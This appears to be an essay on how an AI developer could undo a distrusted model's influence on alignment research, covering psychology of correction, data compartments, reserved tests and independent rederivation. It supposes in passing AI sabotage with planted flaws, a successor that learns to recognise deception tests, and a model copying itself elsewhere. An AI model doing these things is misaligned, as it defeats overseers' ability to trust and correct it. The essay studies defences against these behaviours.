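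Failed replication exposed none of the five. Laboratories around the world spent up to two years trying to repeat Schön's experiments, but researchers who failed often blamed their own technique and seldom published. Duplicated graphs eventually exposed him. Stapel's junior colleagues reported him, and Baggerly and Coombes found the errors in Potti's work by reanalysing his data. Readers became suspicious of Boldt because the numbers in one paper were too regular.

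The beta-blocker case fits the theory less well, because a failed replication did exist. The large trial that dominated the later meta-analysis was published in 2008. It had more than 8,000 patients and found more deaths among those who took the drug. The European guideline published the following year still recommended the treatment, on the view that a lower dose started earlier would be safer. That argument was reasonable, but its main support came from DECREASE. Similarly, if a human-written test found a problem in a successor model, an AI company could explain it away with the distrusted model's own research.

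Replication mattered a great deal afterwards, because once the tainted studies were gone, only independent trials could show whether starch or beta-blockers were harmful. Replication works well when people already know which claims to test, but it doesn't identify the reviews and guidelines that relied on the old answer. It is also slow. In VITALITY, the median trial stayed in the literature for 21 months before its retraction, and a quarter stayed for about seven and a half years or more. An AI developer might train several successor models in 21 months, each partly on the work of the one before.

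## Do a discredited AI's ideas persist in the researchers who worked with it?

A developer can make its training software reject a withdrawn dataset, but it can't control what its engineers remember. Some of them will have spent months reading the distrusted model's reports and formed views about which training methods work and which dangers are small. Psychologists have found that people often keep using information after learning that it was wrong, a tendency called the *continued influence effect*.

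The best-known demonstration that people keep using information after it has been corrected comes from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a correction said the closet had been empty. When the researchers asked about the fire afterwards, many participants still used the paint and gas to explain it. This was as common among people who read the correction immediately after the claim as among those who read it later.

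Most of them probably hadn't forgotten the correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* used the same story, and 65% of participants who read a plain correction relied on the false information at least once while also acknowledging the correction. With a story about a van crash, only 22% did so.

On average, misinformation has only a small influence after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of misinformation (r = –0.05, p = 0.045). That correlation corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size, and it is barely significant at the usual 0.05 level.

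A distrusted model's conclusions may be unusually hard to correct. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well if the source had seemed credible, if people had seen the claim several times, or if the correction came late. All three conditions would hold if a trusted model had put the same conclusion in dozens of reports over several months before it was discredited. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their finding that attempts to correct misinformation about science fail on average, replying to a critique by Butler and colleagues, who argue that such corrections do work.

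### Why a correction needs a replacement

People rely less on a false explanation if the correction gives them another one. In the warehouse story, evidence of arson can replace the paint and gas. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested a leading theory of why this helps. According to the theory, people build a mental model of an event, and removing the cause leaves a gap that a new explanation can fill. Without one, they may prefer a discredited explanation to none. Even with a replacement, people often still rely on the false explanation to some extent.

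An undercutting defeater removes the support for an explanation without supplying another. Suppose a model concluded that a successor's deception scores fell because a new training method made the successor more honest. If the developer later stops trusting the model, the lower scores still need an explanation, and "we don't know" is less satisfying than the old one.

*Did he or didn't he?* notes that studies disagree about whether retracted accusations still affect people's impressions of someone. One possible reason is that a retracted claim persists only when it fits with other things people have learned about the person. If so, researchers would find it harder to give up a theory that explains many test results than a single wrong number.

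### Discrediting the source

A developer will often know that a model is untrustworthy before knowing which of its claims are false. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) tested whether discrediting a source is enough to reduce people's reliance on its claims. In the study, 292 people read invented news articles. In one, a researcher said that a blood pressure drug also relieved symptoms of menopause. Depending on the version, another expert then said that the researcher had taken funding from the drug's maker and hidden it, that the claim was false, or both. About a minute after reading, participants answered questions that measured their reliance on the claim on a scale from 0 to 10.

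| What the article contained | Average reliance |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6.87 |
| The claim, with its source discredited | 5.17 |
| The claim, with a correction | 4.62 |
| The claim, with both | 4.17 |
| No claim | 4.11 |

Discrediting the source removed about 62% of the claim's influence, correcting the claim removed about 82%, and doing both removed nearly all of it.

The type of accusation may matter too. Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier study in which accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest or of fabricating data reduced belief in the scientist's claim as much as challenging the claim itself. Calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. If engineers react the same way, they will discount a saboteur's work but keep believing a model that made honest, systematic mistakes, even though those mistakes could be just as damaging.

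In that experiment, the source lost credibility within moments of making the claim. Hey and colleagues studied what happens when people learn about a source's credibility later. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had closed its intake from a river full of dead fish. One man blamed a pharmaceutical company, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Some participants learned before each statement whether the speaker was a reliable journalist or a blogger with a poor record. Others learned this only after reading the statement and answering questions about what had happened.

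All the participants took a test 45 minutes later. Those who had known about the speakers from the start relied less on the accusation if it came from the unreliable blogger. For those who found out afterwards, the accuser's reliability made no measurable difference. People who didn't yet know who was speaking had accepted the accusation about as readily as people who thought it came from a reliable journalist.

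The second group is more like engineers who absorbed a model's work while they still trusted it. But the two experiments differed in more than timing. Ecker and colleagues explicitly told readers to disregard the claim, while participants who got the late descriptions in the other study learned only what kind of person had made the claim. Hey and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have forgotten the descriptions. An AI developer that announces it no longer trusts a model should also list the conclusions for staff to set aside.

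People, rather than the model, should probably correct the model's claims. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the original source, but Ecker and Antonio found that retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect.

*Article retracted, but the message lives on* (Greitemeyer, 2014) tested whether people still believe a scientific finding after learning that it was retracted. Two groups of participants read about a study that linked height with helpful behaviour, and one group then learned that the article had been retracted because its data were fabricated. That group believed the finding less than the other did, but more than a third group that had never heard of it. The remaining belief seemed to come from explanations participants had thought up themselves.

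Zwaan (2014) suggested that researchers might take a retraction more seriously than students do. He also relayed Greitemeyer's point that the finding was implausible to begin with, and that a retraction might reduce belief in a more plausible finding by less. Scientists do keep citing retracted papers, but some may not know about the retractions.

### Learning an AI's mistakes

Working with an AI every day differs from reading a false claim because it can teach people a way of making judgements. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Participants judged from images of dark and light cells whether patients had an invented disease. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light meant that the patient had the disease, and for the other half the rule was reversed. A simulated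 AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 images but was wrong about all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

In an experiment with 199 people, some classified images with advice from an AI that was wrong about ten of them. They misjudged 35% of those ten, while people working alone found the task easy and misjudged only about 6%. Everyone then classified 25 more images without help. The people who had used the AI still got 18% of the images that were 40% dark wrong, compared with 5% for those who had never used it. They also leaned towards the AI's answer on images split evenly between dark and light, although the AI had never shown them how to classify such images.

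In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was switched off. About 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, so noticing errors did not protect everyone from copying them.

These results show that people can pick up an AI's errors, but not that they would keep them after learning the AI was untrustworthy. The researchers switched the AI off without discrediting it. Participants were students and online volunteers who used it for a few minutes. They may have made some of the later errors because they were slow to adjust to working alone.

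*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a similar drift. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that was biased towards "sad". Before working with the AI, they chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "sad" in 56.3% of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's answer for that group, and this rose to 61.4% by the final set of trials. Working with other people's answers did not increase the bias in this way.

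Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements. An engineer could therefore have learned both good and bad habits from a distrusted model, and may not be able to tell which are which.

Some evidence about experts comes from a case study by Kwong and colleagues, described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Clinicians' decisions changed after they repeatedly saw an AI's predictions, and Kwong and colleagues thought the clinicians had intuitively worked out the AI's criteria and begun to use them. None of these experiments involved alignment researchers. Alignment researchers' training might make them more suspicious of an AI's conclusions, but they also see far more of its work than a volunteer sees in 15 minutes.

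Conversations with an AI can change beliefs for much longer than these experiments lasted. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change had not faded two months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that roughly 40% of the immediate effect on political opinions remained after a month. The first result is mostly good news, because the AI's arguments were largely accurate. Neither study tested whether people would return to their earlier views after learning that the AI was untrustworthy.

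### Beliefs without their reasons

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people seldom keep track of why they believe things, because remembering every reason would clutter their minds with details they almost never need. If a reason later turns out to be bad, even careful people may not know which of their beliefs came from it. A truth maintenance system avoids this problem by storing every reason.

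Harman gives the example of a student, Karen, who receives aptitude test results. According to the results, she is good at science and music but not at history, although she has done well in history and badly in music. She decides that her history course must have been easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music. Days later, she learns that the results were someone else's. She can easily discard the scores, but she may go on thinking that the history course was easy without remembering that the scores were her only reason for thinking so.

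If a now-distrusted model's report persuaded an engineer that deception is rare in a certain kind of model, she may have concluded that a colleague's earlier warning was a false alarm. Withdrawing the report won't remind her to reconsider the warning.

Harman did not think that people in this position are necessarily irrational. In his view, someone should give up a belief after concluding that the reasons for it were bad, but not merely because they have forgotten the reasons. Otherwise people would have to give up most of what they know. They may also have found other support for the belief since they formed it.

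Suppose an engineer starts with even odds that a training method works. An AI model runs experiments whose results she judges nine times as likely if the method works than if it doesn't, which raises her confidence to 90%. Her own experiment gives a result three times as likely if the method works, which raises it to 96%. If she then learns that the model is untrustworthy and disregards its results, her confidence should fall to 75%. She shouldn't return to 50%, because her own experiment still counts, or stay at 96%, because she has lost most of her evidence.

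But her experiment may be less independent of the model than it seems. If she dismissed two bad runs as faulty because the model had already convinced her that the method worked, she should give the experiment less weight. Karen could make the same mistake by citing the easy history course as evidence that she has no talent for history.

Harman's argument also can't fully explain the warehouse experiments, in which people remembered the correction and still used the false information. Keeping better track of reasons should therefore help, but it may not be enough.

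### What a research team can do

A warning is easy to give, but it works best before people start using the AI. In their later study, Vicente and Matute told some participants at the start that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the AI was switched off, those participants misjudged 13% or 14% of the images it had got wrong, depending on the version of the task, compared with 24% or 31% for participants who weren't warned. The warning had no significant effect on how people classified evenly split images. In another experiment, people who had received it still made more errors than people who had never used the AI.

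*Written reasons* would directly address the problem Harman described. If a team notes the evidence for each conclusion when adopting it, much as Rasheed and colleagues propose, it can later search the notes instead of relying on memory. None of the experiments on inherited AI errors tested this, and related research suggests that it could backfire. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people invented case studies linking risk-taking to either better or worse performance as a firefighter. Participants kept believing in the link after learning that the cases were fictitious, and explaining why it might be true seemed to make the belief harder to give up. The notes should therefore record the evidence and its source without arguing for the conclusion.

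*Using reviewers who never saw the model's work* has some indirect support. In Vicente and Matute's first study, people who had never used the AI made few of its errors. However, they were classifying images, not reviewing research, and nobody asked them to correct the answers of people who had used the AI. To keep their judgement independent, reviewers should receive the original question and the raw data, but not the model's report or a summary by someone who has read it. A company whose staff all use the same model may have to bring in outsiders, much as Oliver North's prosecutors needed witnesses who had not heard his testimony.

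*Searching for alternatives* has the most direct experimental support. In *Inoculation and Counterexplanation*, Craig Anderson (1982) found that people gave up more of a discredited theory if they had to explain how the opposite could be true. The experiments on replacement explanations also suggest that people need a new answer to replace the old one. A developer could search the distrusted model's logs for hypotheses it had considered and rejected, then assign someone to make the best case for each and test the plausible ones.

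In the earlier example, the deception scores might have fallen because the successor had learned to recognise the tests. The team could check this by writing new tests that look like the successor's ordinary work. The logs won't contain alternatives that the model never mentioned, so people who haven't read the logs should also list the alternatives they can think of.

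## Can research be organised so that less has to be undone?

Reviewers who have never read a distrusted model's work, and checkpoints that predate it, will be available only if somebody set them aside while people still trusted the model. Setting them aside is part of *compartmentalisation*, which limits how far one contributor's work can spread, whereas provenance records show where it went.

Compartments help only if they separate work the developer still trusts from work it no longer trusts. In Anthropic's August study, five agents shared results through a forum, so one agent's mistake could reach the other four. Closing the forum would have contained the mistake, but it wouldn't have helped a developer that stopped trusting Claude Opus 4.8, because all five agents ran on that model. A developer that may come to distrust a whole model needs a separate compartment for each model or family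 of related models.

### Keeping one model's data together

With SISA, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data, the cost of removing a distrusted model's examples depends on how many shards they are in. Suppose there are 20 equal shards and the developer places *k* examples at random. One example misses a particular shard with probability 0.95, so all *k* miss it with probability 0.95ᵏ. The average number of shards that contain at least one of the examples is therefore

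20(1 − 0.95ᵏ).

| Examples from the distrusted model | Shards to retrain, random placement | Shards to retrain, all placed together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 1 |

The last column is correct as long as the examples fit into one shard, which holds 5% of the data. A model that wrote 30% of the data would fill six shards, but 14 would remain untouched. Keeping the examples together also limits the harm before anyone notices it, because the 20 models answer by majority vote and one bad model can change the result only when the others are almost evenly split. However, a model that learns from a single source will probably be worse than the rest.

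A developer that trains one large model can instead separate data by when it enters training. In the earlier example, pretraining took 100 units of compute and later training took 30. If the developer mixes in AI-written text from the start, removing it means repeating all 130 units. If the developer adds that text only in the last 10 units of pretraining, removing it means repeating those 10 and the 30 units of later training, or 40 in total.

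### Parts of a network that can be deleted

*Gradient routing* is meant to confine what a model learns from certain data to one part of the network, which the developer can later delete. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on the current examples. Gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments, so that chosen examples alter only chosen weights.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gradient Routing* on a small language model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees.

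1. They added extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. They trained the model from scratch. On selected words in the forest stories, they directed the learning in those layers to the extra neurons.
3. They deleted the extra neurons, then trained the model briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

When Cloud and colleagues had labelled only some of the forest stories, this worked better than retraining without the labelled ones, although the model became worse at other stories. They call the likely explanation *absorption*. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests, the model also uses them for unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network has less to learn from those stories.

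Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much still gets through. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine its knowledge of Spanish to a part they could delete. In one run, 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Spanish had no label. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as if it had seen 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. They also removed biology from a larger model trained on Wikipedia, which then took 350 training steps to relearn it, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method. Routing made training about 5% or 6% less efficient.

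*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, on models with up to five billion parameters. The models had a separate small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. After training, the developer could delete any combination of modules, and the results were close to those of models that had never seen the deleted modules' data. Training one modular model took about a fifth of the compute needed to train the five separate models it matched. A developer could similarly give each AI contributor its own module, and wouldn't have to guess in advance which contributor it would later distrust.

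But all these experiments sorted data by subject, not by author. Text about viruses looks different from text about nuclear reactors, whereas an AI's examples of good code review may look much like a human's. If some of the AI's examples were unlabelled, absorption might not direct them to the right module. It might also pull what the model learns from human examples into the AI's module, so that deleting the module would remove good work.

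The experiments also mostly measured how well a model predicted text, which indicates what it knows but not how it tends to behave. The nearest evidence on behaviour is a toy experiment in which Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid to reach both diamonds and ghosts. They confined each behaviour to its own module, and could then make the agent head for diamonds by using only the diamond module.

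A developer worried about sabotage would also need a strict version of the method. In the main experiments by Roland and colleagues, each batch of specialised data had a 50% chance of also changing the shared part of the network, where its effects would survive deletion. Shilov and colleagues blocked nearly all such changes for labelled data. Nobody yet knows how well the separation survives the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and much of a distrusted model's data may enter at that stage.

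### A reserve that no AI has touched

A developer can also set aside tests and data that no AI has seen or helped to write. Models have probably seen old public exams, because they train on web pages. Keeping a test secret isn't enough if an AI helped people write it. The reserve should also include scoring code written by people, since an untouched test is of little use if a distrusted model wrote the program that marks it.

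The easiest way to exclude a model's influence is to set material aside before the model exists. The developer can record a dated hash of each file so that later changes can be detected. Material written after the model exists is harder to keep free of its influence, because the people writing it have to work without AI tools that their colleagues use. Excluding only one family of models would be easier. A test written with another company's AI could still help to check Claude, though the two models might share blind spots.

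The reserve can be small and still serve as a check on an AI-written test. If a model gets 90% of 300 reserved questions right, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. That is enough to expose an AI-written test that overstates the model's accuracy by 10 points, but not one that overstates it by two. It would also probably miss a flaw that affects only a rare kind of question.

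Testing uses up the reserve of questions, because the model under test is exposed to them and its transcripts may end up in training data. A developer that had 3,000 questions and used 300 fresh ones for each release would run out after ten releases.

### Deriving a result twice

If a result is very important, the developer can have a second team or an unrelated model reach it independently. The software industry has a precedent called *clean-room development*. In the early 1980s, other companies wanted to sell computers that ran the same software as the IBM PC, but they couldn't legally copy its BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine. At Phoenix Technologies, one group studied IBM's code and wrote a description of what it did. A second group, which had never seen the code, wrote a new BIOS from the description.

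Phoenix wanted to show that it hadn't copied IBM's code. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so the first group's description of that code could pass on any idea the group had found in it. A developer that distrusts an AI needs to keep the AI's flawed ideas out of the description, so someone who hasn't relied on the AI should write it, and it should state the problem without the AI's way of solving it.

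Even well-separated teams make some of the same mistakes. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They tested a method in which several teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority answer wins. The method works best if different versions fail on different inputs.

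Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions only by email so that nobody would pick up hints. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

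Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict 127 such inputs (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson didn't think the instructions were to blame, since an earlier project had tested and corrected them. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the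 Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

AI systems show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using agents from five systems and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when chance would predict about 115. Using a different programming language hardly helped. Shape of Code counted the shared failures within each language and found 426 in one and 424 in each of the other two. Since the total was only 429, at least 416 inputs must have caused two or more programs to fail in every language.

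Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for a majority of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a broader set of 224 programming problems, voting among three or five programs gave 43% or 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote every version, voting gave less than 30%.

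Outside programming, too, agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. A second opinion may therefore be less independent when both models are among the best available.

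Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is wrong only 0.4% of the time. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, and they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is wrong 3.7% of the time. That is still lower than the 10% risk with one model, but about nine times as high as the risk with independent errors.

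A second derivation protects better against sabotage by one model than against honest mistakes that many models make, because an unrelated model is unlikely to reproduce a planted flaw but may well share a common misconception. The developer can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by having the second team use a different method. If the first team measured deception with a behavioural test, the second could examine the model's internal activity.

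### Keeping old models and records

Rolling back requires saved checkpoints, which cost little to store compared with the cost of training. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. Resuming training also requires the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, which can make the files several times larger. If the developer saves a checkpoint after every 10 of the 100 units of pretraining, it will repeat an average of about five units more than necessary. It should also keep the data its filters rejected and the logs of who used what.

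The distrusted model is worth keeping because investigators can put it back in old situations and see what it does. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason is that researchers still have a lot to learn from past models. Others are users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare.

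When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the transcript. Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The commitment doesn't mention training data, intermediate checkpoints or logs of the model's work, and an investigator would need those to find out what the model had influenced.

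Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that keeping a model's weights could be reckless if the model turned out to have sufficiently dangerous abilities, such as building biological weapons, because someone might steal the weights or the AI might copy itself elsewhere. In that case, he thinks Anthropic should break its promise to keep them.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI kept its research model's weights but restricted access to them. A developer that destroys a model's weights can still keep its past outputs and logs, but can no longer query the model. It should therefore destroy the weights only when the danger of keeping them clearly outweighs what investigators could learn.

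### How separation leaks

Two teams may think they are working independently when their models have a common ancestor. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A developer that used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing from their agreement. If the models share a base, subliminal learning could also let one pick up the other's traits from harmless-looking data.

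Models with no common ancestor may still have learned from the same web pages. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests shared training data, similar training methods and similar designs as possible explanations. Any published output of a distrusted model can add to the overlap, because other companies' models may train on it or look it up. For example, the learning-rate method from OpenAI's model reached Claude Opus 4.7 through a public contest.

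People carry ideas between compartments too. An engineer who moves from the team that worked with the distrusted model to the team checking its work may bring the model's assumptions with her without realising it. A strict clean-room rule would bar her from the second team, but in a small field the people who know most about a problem have often done both kinds of work. Shared tools can also connect teams that never speak to each other. For example, a fault in a scoring program that both teams use can make their results agree.

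### Is the separation worth its cost?

Some of these measures cost little. Suppose routing makes training 6% more expensive, but would save the developer a complete retraining if it had to remove one model's data. If deleting the module works as well as retraining, routing saves money on average when the chance of needing to remove the data is more than 6%. Saving checkpoints is cheaper still, and keeping a reserve of tests mostly takes people's time.

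Repeating a whole project doubles the work, so a developer could do this only for a few results. Knight and Leveson similarly expected software projects to duplicate only the most critical functions. A developer might repeat the test that decides whether it releases a successor, but would not repeat most of the ten or so experiments that led up to that test.

Competition may well make even this unrealistic. Redwood Research argues that as AI systems improve, developers that avoid relying on them will fall behind. It also suggests that a developer may have to hand over to AIs in a rush, with perhaps a month's lead over its rivals. A company in that position might refuse to spend a week on a second derivation, particularly if it thought a less careful rival would use the week to catch up.

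But a second derivation can run alongside the first, using more compute without necessarily taking longer. The reserve and the checkpoints can be ready before the rush begins. Human work is the hardest to fit in, because people may need months for what an AI does in days.

The loss of combined knowledge is harder to avoid. In the August study, the agents seemed to do worse without their shared forum. Roland and colleagues think that learning from all the subjects together helped their model with each one, an advantage that separately trained models would lack. Separation can also be dangerous. If one team discovers that models can recognise a certain test, every other team using it needs to know.

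Teams can keep much of the benefit of sharing results if they work separately first. Each team would record its result, along with its data and code, before seeing any other team's, but would warn everyone about faulty tests immediately. Once the teams combine their findings, their later work may depend on every model involved. A developer that then stops trusting one of those models can go back to what the other teams recorded before sharing.
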